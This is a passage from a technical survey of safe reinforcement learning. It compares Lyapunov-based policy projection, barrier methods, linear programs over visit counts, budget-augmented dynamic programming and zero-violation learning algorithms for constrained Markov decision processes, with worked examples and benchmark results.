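The gain disappears when actions affect which states the agent reaches. In the variant where the detour at $x_0$ ends the run, expected harm is $p(1+q/2)$. If we start from the cautious baseline, which never visits $x_1$, the averaged constraint does not limit $q$ and permits $(p,q) = (1,1)$, with a harm of 1.5. The separate constraints, with the same constant rule, allow at most $p = 2/3$ and $q = 1$, with a harm of 1. Small steps keep the averaged method from jumping straight to $(1,1)$, but safety then comes from the step size rather than the certificate.

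### Projecting the action

The other method, action projection or $a$-projection, keeps a constraint in each state. It adds a final layer to the policy network, an idea that Dalal and colleagues had used in 2018 for limits on a single step. The network proposes an action $\pi_\theta(x)$, and the layer moves it to the nearest action that satisfies a linear approximation of the Lyapunov constraint:

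$$(a - \pi_B(x))^\top g(x) \le \epsilon, \qquad g(x) = \nabla_a Q_L(x,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_B(x)}.$$

The published version first blends the proposal with the baseline's action, using a weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1. For a single limit, the result is

$$a = (1-\eta)\,\pi_\theta(x) + \eta\,\pi_B(x) - \lambda\,g(x), \qquad \lambda = \Big[\frac{(1-\eta)\,g(x)^\top(\pi_\theta(x)-\pi_B(x)) - \epsilon}{g(x)^\top g(x)}\Big]_+.$$

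Suppose the action is a speed, the baseline speed is 0, harm rises by 2 per unit of speed, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. If the network outputs a speed of 1 and $\eta = 0$, then $\lambda = 0.375$ and the layer reduces the speed to 0.25, which uses exactly the full allowance. The 2019 preprint has a plus sign in front of $\lambda\,g(x)$, which, taken literally, would raise the speed to 1.75.

The approximation underestimates harm where harm curves upwards. If harm equals the square of the speed and the baseline policy drives at 0.5, an allowance of 0.5 permits a speed of 1. The predicted increase in harm is 0.5, but the true increase is 0.75.

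A very cautious baseline, which the exact theory recommends as a starting point, makes this worse. If the baseline already chooses the least harmful action, and that action is not at the edge of the permitted range, the gradient there is zero. The linear constraint then becomes $0 \le \epsilon$ and permits every action, so the projection has no effect and only the blending weight keeps the agent near the baseline.

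*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* also describes a memory problem with projection. Each safe policy includes a layer that uses the baseline's action, and the baseline is the previous safe policy, which has its own such layer. The agent therefore has to keep every earlier policy in memory or distil the result into a plain network, which introduces errors again.

Chow and colleagues add two precautions. When a policy turns out to be unsafe, a safeguard update changes the parameters only to reduce harm, until the policy is safe again. The second precaution is to train with a stricter limit, $d_0(1-\delta)$, to leave a margin for error.

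The 2019 abstract describes problems where an agent must act only through "safe policies", which the published version changes to the more cautious "near-safe policies". The published paper also states that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because they do not account for approximation error, and that the same is true of CPO.

### Simulated robots and a real one

Chow and colleagues tested both projections on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten random seeds each.

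| Task | What counts as harm | Steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point-Circle | each step outside a central strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point-Gather | each bomb collected | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant-Gather | each bomb collected | up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

The Lyapunov agents quickly brought harm below the limit and mostly kept it there, while the Lagrangian agents' harm hovered around the limit. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and violated the limit less. The Lagrangian method earned a much higher return on one task, Point-Circle with DDPG, but broke the limit more often there.

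Some of these limits were easy to meet. Ant-Gather has eight bombs, so if each counts once, no policy can exceed a limit of 10. In the two gathering tasks, collecting a bomb also reduces the reward by 10 or 20 points, so even an unconstrained agent learns to avoid bombs. The comparison with CPO was indirect because Chow and colleagues ran their own PPO version of parameter projection in its place.

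The search for good settings included whether to switch on the safeguard update, and the paper reports the best setting for each algorithm. Readers therefore can't tell from the curves how much of the safety came from the projection and how much from repairs after a violation.

In a harder test, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away without a map, sensing obstacles with a noisy laser scanner. Harm was measured as the total impact energy of its collisions, with a limit of 100. A limit on the total suits this task because the robot may brush against a wall but should not ram it. Over 50 training runs, the Lyapunov agents reached the goal within the energy limit more often than the other agents. However, every algorithm, including the Lyapunov ones, finished training with average harm above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and randomness,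 and suggest that the limit may have been too strict.

One of the action-projection policies then drove a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 kilometres per hour. This policy's training had ended over its constraint limit. The robot drove 500 metres through an office in five repetitions of 12 tasks. It avoided furniture and people, wobbled in a way the simulation had not shown (probably because its wheels slipped), and sometimes stopped when it found no clear path. The test shows that the policy transfers from simulation, but it gives little evidence about the value of the Lyapunov constraints because no other method drove the real robot.

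### A barrier instead of a projection

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (LBPO) keeps the same constraints but gives the agent a reason to stay away from their edge. It adds a penalty to the objective in every sampled state:

$$\psi(x) = -\beta\log\Big(\epsilon - \big[Q_D(x,\pi_\theta(x)) - Q_D(x,\pi_B(x))\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the extra harm of the new action. As it approaches $\epsilon$, the penalty grows without limit. The method also caps how far the policy may move in one update and uses a search to shorten steps that fail the Lyapunov check.

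LBPO uses only the gradient of the penalty at the baseline, where the bracket is zero. That gradient is $\beta/\epsilon$ times the gradient of harm, so the barrier acts as a penalty on harm with weight $\beta/\epsilon$. With the usual setting $\beta = 0.005$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.1 when the slack is 5, 1 when it is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.05. LBPO raises the weight as the slack shrinks, which leaves a margin for errors in $Q_D$, whereas the Lagrangian method raises its weight only after a violation.

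The paper tested this on 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that must reach goals or push boxes among hazards. The limit on harm was 25, and each method was run with three random seeds. The constrained methods designed to start safely all began from the same policy, trained beforehand to minimise harm alone. The comparison also included BACKTRACK, a deliberately simple method built for the paper, which uses the safeguard update without the projection. It trains only for the task while the current policy is safe. When the policy becomes unsafe, it trains only to reduce harm until harm is back under the limit.

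The table averages the results over the eight tasks with the two simpler robots. Returns are relative to unconstrained PPO.

| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without constraints | almost 100% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| Lyapunov action projection | 49% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

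These are poor results for methods meant to make training safe. Half of the policies that action projection produced exceeded the limit, as did more than half of CPO's. The paper concludes that the recovery rule alone is enough to explain the performance of CPO and action projection. That goes slightly too far, because BACKTRACK exceeded the limit more often than action projection on six of the eight tasks. The projections seem to have prevented some violations while considerably reducing return.

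The figure for action projection calls for caution. The LBPO paper uses its own implementation because no original code was available, and names distillation error as one cause of that implementation's violations.

LBPO did much better, with at most 4 percent of its policies unsafe on every task except PointGoal2. There, 34 percent were unsafe, but even training only to minimize harm had failed to find a safe policy. On the four tasks with a third, four-legged robot, most constrained methods had few or no violations, but none earned more than 8 percent of PPO's return, so they were probably safe because the robot barely moved.

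A smaller experiment supports the explanation that the margin absorbs estimation errors. An agent moves on a plane for ten steps, and both reward and harm grow with its distance from the start. With fewer samples for estimating harm, violations by CPO and action projection rose quickly, while LBPO's rose less. A larger $\beta$ makes the agent more cautious. For each task, $\beta$ was chosen by trying four values and picking the one that best balanced harm and reward, which is harmless in a simulator but would mean several unsafe training runs on real equipment.

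### Unfamiliar observations

A fixed margin helps when the estimates of harm are slightly wrong everywhere. It helps less when the agent meets something new, because networks tend to be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. Jeddi and colleagues address this by training an ensemble of networks on different resamples of the data, with random parts of each network switched off (dropout). They use the spread of the networks' outputs to estimate the probability that an action will violate the constraint, and the agent prefers actions for which this probability is low.

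They also replace the current observation with a summary of past ones, computed by a Transformer, a network that weighs all items of a sequence against each other. This matters for the certificate as well as for performance, because the Lyapunov inequality assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the agent sees only the present position of a moving obstacle, two situations with different future harm look the same, and no single value of $L$ is accurate for both.

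Jeddi and colleagues report better returns and better constraint satisfaction in grid worlds with fixed and moving obstacles, including some that the agent can only partly see. But the method still only estimates the probability of a violation, and networks trained on similar data can produce similar outputs that are all wrong.

Avoiding unfamiliar states is also a different aim from limiting expected harm, although Lyapunov functions appear in work on both. In the two-state example, an agent could take each shortcut thousands of times and know its consequences perfectly. Both states would then be familiar, but the agent would still break the limit by taking both shortcuts.

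The same caution applies to regions of attraction and barrier functions, which keep a system inside a set of states, and to Abate and colleagues' 2026 certificates for rules about infinite runs. Anyone who claims that a learned policy has a Lyapunov certificate should therefore say which quantity the function bounds and whether anyone has checked the inequality in all states or only in those in the training data.

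## Exact routes to the best safe policy

A certificate fixed in advance can exclude the best safe policy because it divides the limit on harm among the states before anyone knows the right division. Other methods find the division and the policy together, or avoid dividing the limit by counting harm as it happens. Some of these methods find the best safe policy exactly, but they require known transition probabilities, a larger state, or a different kind of limit.

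### Solving for visit counts

Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reduces a finite CMDP to a linear program. Its unknowns are the visit counts $\rho(x,a)$, the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$:

$$\min_{\rho \ge 0}\ \sum_{x,a}\rho(x,a)\,c(x,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x,a}\rho(x,a)\,d(x,a) \le d_0,$$

$$\sum_a \rho(x,a) = \mathbf{1}\{x=x_0\} + \sum_{x',a'}P(x|x',a')\,\rho(x',a') \quad\text{in every state except the end}.$$

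The flow constraints on the second line require departures to equal arrivals in each state, with one extra arrival at the start state because the run begins there. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a|x) = \rho(x,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(x,a')$.

In the two-state example, let $u$ and $v$ be the expected numbers of shortcuts at $x_0$ and $x_1$. The flow constraints leave $1-u$ detours at $x_0$ and $1/2 - v$ at $x_1$, so the program minimises $2.5 - 2u - v$ subject to $u + v \le 1$, $u \le 1$ and $v \le 1/2$. The solution is $u = 1$, $v = 0$, with a task cost of 0.5. If the limit is 1.25, $v$ rises to $1/4$. The agent visits $x_1$ half a time per run on average, so it takes the shortcut there with probability $q = (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2$.

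With one safety limit, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state. This is because some optimal solution of the linear program is a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has no more non-zero unknowns than there are constraints. The program has one flow constraint per state plus the safety limit, so at most one visited state can have two actions with positive counts.

$L$ does not appear in the program, but it can be computed from the solution. Evaluating the optimal policy gives $D_{\pi^*}(x_0) = 1$ and $D_{\pi^*}(x_1) = 0$, which is the only certificate that admits the optimal policy when the limit binds. This certificate is available only after the program is solved, so it can't guide the search, but it lets someone who distrusts the solver check the policy's safety with one inequality per state.

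A second certificate proves that no safe policy is cheaper. It comes from the dual linear program, which Altman derived for total costs in 1998, and consists of a price $\lambda \ge 0$ and a function $V$, zero at the end state, with

$$V(x) \le c(x,a) + \lambda\,d(x,a) + \sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x') \quad\text{for every state and action}.$$

Adding these inequalities along a run gives $V(x_0) \le C_\pi(x_0) + \lambda D_\pi(x_0)$ for every policy. A safe policy has $D_\pi(x_0) \le d_0$, so its $C_\pi(x_0)$ is at least $V(x_0) - \lambda d_0$. In the example, $\lambda = 1.5$, $V(x_0) = 2$ and $V(x_1) = 1$ satisfy the inequalities and give a lower bound of $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, which the policy $(1,0)$ achieves.

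When some policies never end, the flow constraints allow solutions in which visits circulate in a closed loop that the agent never enters, because arrivals equal departures there too. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear program to such problems by assuming that every step has a positive cost, so any such loop increases the total cost.

Chow and colleagues knew about the linear program but thought it was unclear how to extend it to unknown transition probabilities or very large state spaces. Size is a problem even when the probabilities are known. In their timing test, the program took over 2.6 hours on a grid of 3,600 squares.

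### Choosing the budget along with the action

Dynamic programming can also find the exact optimum if the state includes the remaining expected budget $b$. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the budget it will have in each possible next state. Piunovskiy (2006, *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*) credits this form of the method to Chen and Blankenship (2004, *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control*).

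Let $V(x,b)$ be the lowest expected task cost from $x$ when expected harm from there may not exceed $b$. With randomised actions,

$$V(x,b) = \min_{\pi(\cdot|x),\; b' \ge 0}\ \sum_a\pi(a|x)\Big[c(x,a) + \sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,V(x',b'(x'))\Big]$$

subject to

$$\sum_a\pi(a|x)\Big[d(x,a) + \sum_{x'}P(x'|x,a)\,b'(x')\Big] \le b.$$

This is the Lyapunov constraint with $b$ in place of $L(x)$ and $b'(x')$ in place of $L(x')$. The 2018 method fixes these values before optimising the policy, whereas here the minimisation is over both the values and the action probabilities.

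In the two-state example, an agent at $x_1$ with budget $b$ can take the shortcut with probability up to $b$, so $V(x_1,b) = 1 - \min(b,1)$. At $x_0$ it chooses $p$ and a budget $b_1$ for $x_1$:

$$V(x_0,1) = \min_{p + b_1/2 \,\le\, 1}\ 2(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \min(b_1,1)\big).$$

The best choice is $p = 1$ and $b_1 = 0$, with a cost of 0.5. Setting $b_1$ to 1/2 or 1 instead would raise the cost to 0.75 or 1, the same costs as fixing $L(x_1)$ at those values.

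One calculation solves the problem for every harm limit $b$. In this example, $V(x_0,b)$ is $2.5 - 2b$ up to $b = 1$, then $1.5 - b$ up to $b = 1.5$, and zero after that. The slopes show how much the task cost falls for each extra unit of harm allowed. This rate changes from 2 to 1 at $b = 1$, which is why every Lagrange multiplier between 1 and 2 gave the right policy.

The method adds a continuous variable, the budget, whose range can exceed the original limit. In the earlier problem with a limit of 2, it finds the optimum only if the budgets searched at $x_1$ include 5. On the 25-by-25 grid, 100 budget levels would turn 625 states into 62,500, each requiring a choice of next budgets.

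A policy can keep expected harm within the limit even with a coarse set of budget levels. If the best next budget lies between two levels, the agent can choose randomly between them so that the average equals that budget. The approximation then worsens only the task cost.

*Constrained Markovian decision processes* (Piunovskiy and Mao, 2000) had earlier enlarged the state differently, using the probability distribution over the original states plus one remaining budget for the whole distribution. In the two-state example, this budget is $1-p$ after the first step, and the agent then chooses $q$ subject to $q/2 \le 1-p$. Piunovskiy considers the two approaches almost equivalent computationally. That is reasonable for his example, a queue that is either free or busy, but on the grid the distribution would need 624 separate numbers.

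Both approaches rely on randomisation. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) instead derives a recursion for deterministic stationary policies. The recursion relates a CMDP to smaller constrained problems built from it.

### Tracking the harm already done

A simpler extra variable is the budget left after the harm actually done so far. This changes the problem, because the limit then applies to every run instead of the average over runs.

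Piunovskiy solved the problem this way in 2006. He made the task cost infinite once a run exceeds its limit, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, brought the same construction to modern reinforcement learning. Their remaining budget $z$ starts at $d_0$ and changes according to

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - d(x_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for harm. The division by $\gamma$ accounts for later harm counting less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an unused budget of 1 becomes about 1.11 at the next step.

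In the two-state example without discounting, an agent under the stricter limit that takes the first shortcut has no budget left at $x_1$ and must take the detour there. Its expected task cost is 0.5, the same as under the average limit. If the detour at $x_1$ costs 5 instead, the two problems have different solutions. The best policy under the average limit, $(1/2,1)$, has an expected cost of 1 but sometimes causes two units of harm. Under the stricter limit, the best policy takes the first detour and saves the budget for $x_1$, at a cost of 2.

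The stricter limit, which applies to every run rather than to the average, may have no solution, as Piunovskiy warns. On the 2018 grid, random slips alone can produce any path, including one that steps on and off an obstacle six times. No policy can therefore keep every run within five hits unless the agent is sure to finish before a sixth, although many policies keep the average within five.

Learning algorithms cannot use infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues assign a finite cost $n$ to each step over budget. They prove that the resulting problem satisfies a Bellman equation and that its optimal values converge to those of the infinite-cost problem as $n$ grows. If the infinite-cost problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy is also optimal among those that stay within budget with probability one.

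For a fixed penalty $n$, the optimal policy can still be unsafe. Suppose an action saves one unit of task cost but exceeds the budget in one run in a thousand. The action is worthwhile if the total penalty for exceeding the budget is below 1,000. But very large penalties can disrupt training. In a double-pendulum task, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high harm, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

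On a pendulum task, the paper's agents stayed within the budget in all test runs, while the Lagrangian and CPO agents exceeded it in some runs. The paper describes this as safety with probability one, but the tests covered only 100 runs for each of five random seeds, and 500 safe runs would be consistent with a violation rate of about 0.6 percent. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method does not address violations during training.

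Because the budget is part of the state, one network can learn policies for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained an agent with random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested it with budgets of 40 and 80. It stayed within these budgets more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

### Estimating past harm instead of tracking it

The backward value functions of Satija and colleagues avoid the extra variable and keep the policy stationary, but their local rule can exclude the optimum. Their main safety theorem assumes that every policy can eventually lead from any state to any other, and that successive policies satisfy

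$$D_{TV}(x) \le \frac{d_0 - D_{\pi_k}(x_0)}{2D_{\max}T^2} \quad\text{in every state},$$

where $T$ is the length of a run and $D_{TV}$ is the distance between the two policies' action probabilities.

The right-hand side has the same form as the slack term in Assumption 1 of the 2018 paper, but it limits the distance between consecutive policies, which the algorithm can control, rather than the distance to an unknown optimal policy.

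The step size alone is enough to make the new policy safe, whether or not that policy satisfies the backward rule. A step of this size adds at most half the slack to expected harm, by the same bound as in the argument about binding limits.

Such steps are also tiny. Satija and colleagues tested a 12-by-12 grid with 200-step runs, 10 units of harm per pit and a harm limit of 20. Even with the whole limit unused, the theorem would allow a change of only 0.0025 percent per update, so it would take at least 40,000 updates to fully replace one action with another.

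Their agents started from random policies and used recovery updates after violations, so the tests did not reproduce the theorem's conditions. On the grid, the agents stayed within the limit more reliably than the Lyapunov method but earned somewhat less reward. They also did better on most simulated robot tasks, though some PPO runs on Point-Circle got stuck with unsafe policies. The backward rule may be useful in practice even though the theorem's safety guarantee does not need it.

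### Zero violation while learning

Researchers have since extended the visit-count approach to unknown transition probabilities. For problems with finitely many states and runs of fixed length, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that every policy their algorithm runs is safe with high probability. After $T$ runs, the final policy's distance from the optimum is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. They credit several papers from 2021 to 2025 with similar safety guarantees for a single objective.

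The algorithm estimates reward optimistically to encourage exploration, and harm pessimistically to avoid unsafe policies. It then averages the visit counts of the policies it has run, which keeps expected harm within the limit, and derives the final policy from that average.

The guarantee requires a known policy whose expected harm is also known and is strictly below the limit. The gap between that harm and the limit leaves room for exploration. In the two-state example, the cautious baseline does no harm and no policy can do more than two units of harm per run. With a limit of 1, the agent could therefore follow any unfamiliar policy in half its runs, chosen at random, and keep its expected harm within the limit. On the 2018 grid, with a limit of 5 and at most 200 hits per run, the same reasoning would allow only one run in 40.

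If the agent knows the strictly safe policy but not its harm, Li and colleagues estimate the harm conservatively and keep the zero-violation guarantee. If it knows neither, it must first find a strictly safe policy, and the total violation during learning is bounded by a constant.

### Limits on individual steps

Li and colleagues also cover stepwise constraints, which limit the expected harm at a given time step, averaged over all the states the agent may be in. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, use nearly the same name for a stricter rule that limits the mean harm of each decision. The older step-wise rule is between these two in strictness, because it lets the agent randomise but applies separately in each state. With a limit of $1/2$ per step, the three rules give different results in the two-state example.

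| Limit of 1/2 on | Permitted policies | Lowest task cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm at each time step | $p \le 1/2$, any $q$ | 1 |
| Average harm in each state | $p \le 1/2$, $q \le 1/2$ | 1.25 |
| Harm of each action taken | no shortcuts | 2.5 |

The strictest rule is the easiest to plan with. Zuo and colleagues work backwards from the last step, keeping only actions whose mean harm is within the limit and which cannot lead to a state with no permitted actions. Ordinary dynamic programming then finds the best policy. Such a restriction can also make learning easier, because it may remove actions with unpredictable consequences.

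Their algorithm has to learn which actions are safe, and it needs no safe policy to start from, only the existence of one. It therefore violates the limit at first. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of length $H$ and $K$ runs, the total violation is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{SAK} + S^2AH^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per run therefore approaches zero as $K$ grows. On a problem the size of the 2018 grid, however, the second term is about 60 billion, while a single run can add at most 200. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound tells us nothing until the agent has completed more than 300 million runs.

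*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must never enter a set of failure states, even when an adversary disturbs its movements. The method learns a safety value, based on how far the current policy stays from failure, and uses it to cap the task value. Because the cap compares safety margins with rewards, the two need compatible scales.

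Rao and colleagues' Bellman operator is a contraction when the safety value is held fixed, as is the safe Bellman operator with a fixed $L$. But the safety value changes with the policy, so the combined update may not be a contraction. They therefore update the safety value faster than the task value and prove convergence for finite problems. The safety guarantee applies only after convergence. Their neural-network agents had almost no violations in tests.

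The table compares these methods with safe policy iteration. "Safe while learning" refers to the policies an agent runs before it finishes learning. The two planning methods do not have to run any policies during that time.

| Method | What it limits | Knowledge needed | Safe while learning | Optimality | Main computational cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | expected total harm | transition probabilities, safe baseline | yes | not guaranteed | a small linear program per state in each round |
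| Visit-count program | expected total harm | transition probabilities | no learning | exact | one large linear program |
| Budget in the state | expected total harm | transition probabilities | no learning | exact, apart from budget rounding | a continuous extra variable |
| Satija and colleagues | expected total harm | safe starting policy | yes, with exact values and tiny updates | not guaranteed | a backward value function |
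| Sootla and colleagues | total harm in every run | none | no | exact for an infinite penalty, if a finite-cost optimum exists | an extra state variable |
| Li and colleagues | expected harm, in total or at one time step | strictly safe policy and its harm | yes, with high probability | approaches the optimum | repeated optimisation over visit counts |
| Zuo and colleagues | mean harm of each decision | none, but a safe policy must exist | no, but total violation is bounded | average loss approaches zero | repeated planning over all states and time steps |
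| Rao and colleagues | entry into failure states | none | no | on convergence | two linked value functions |
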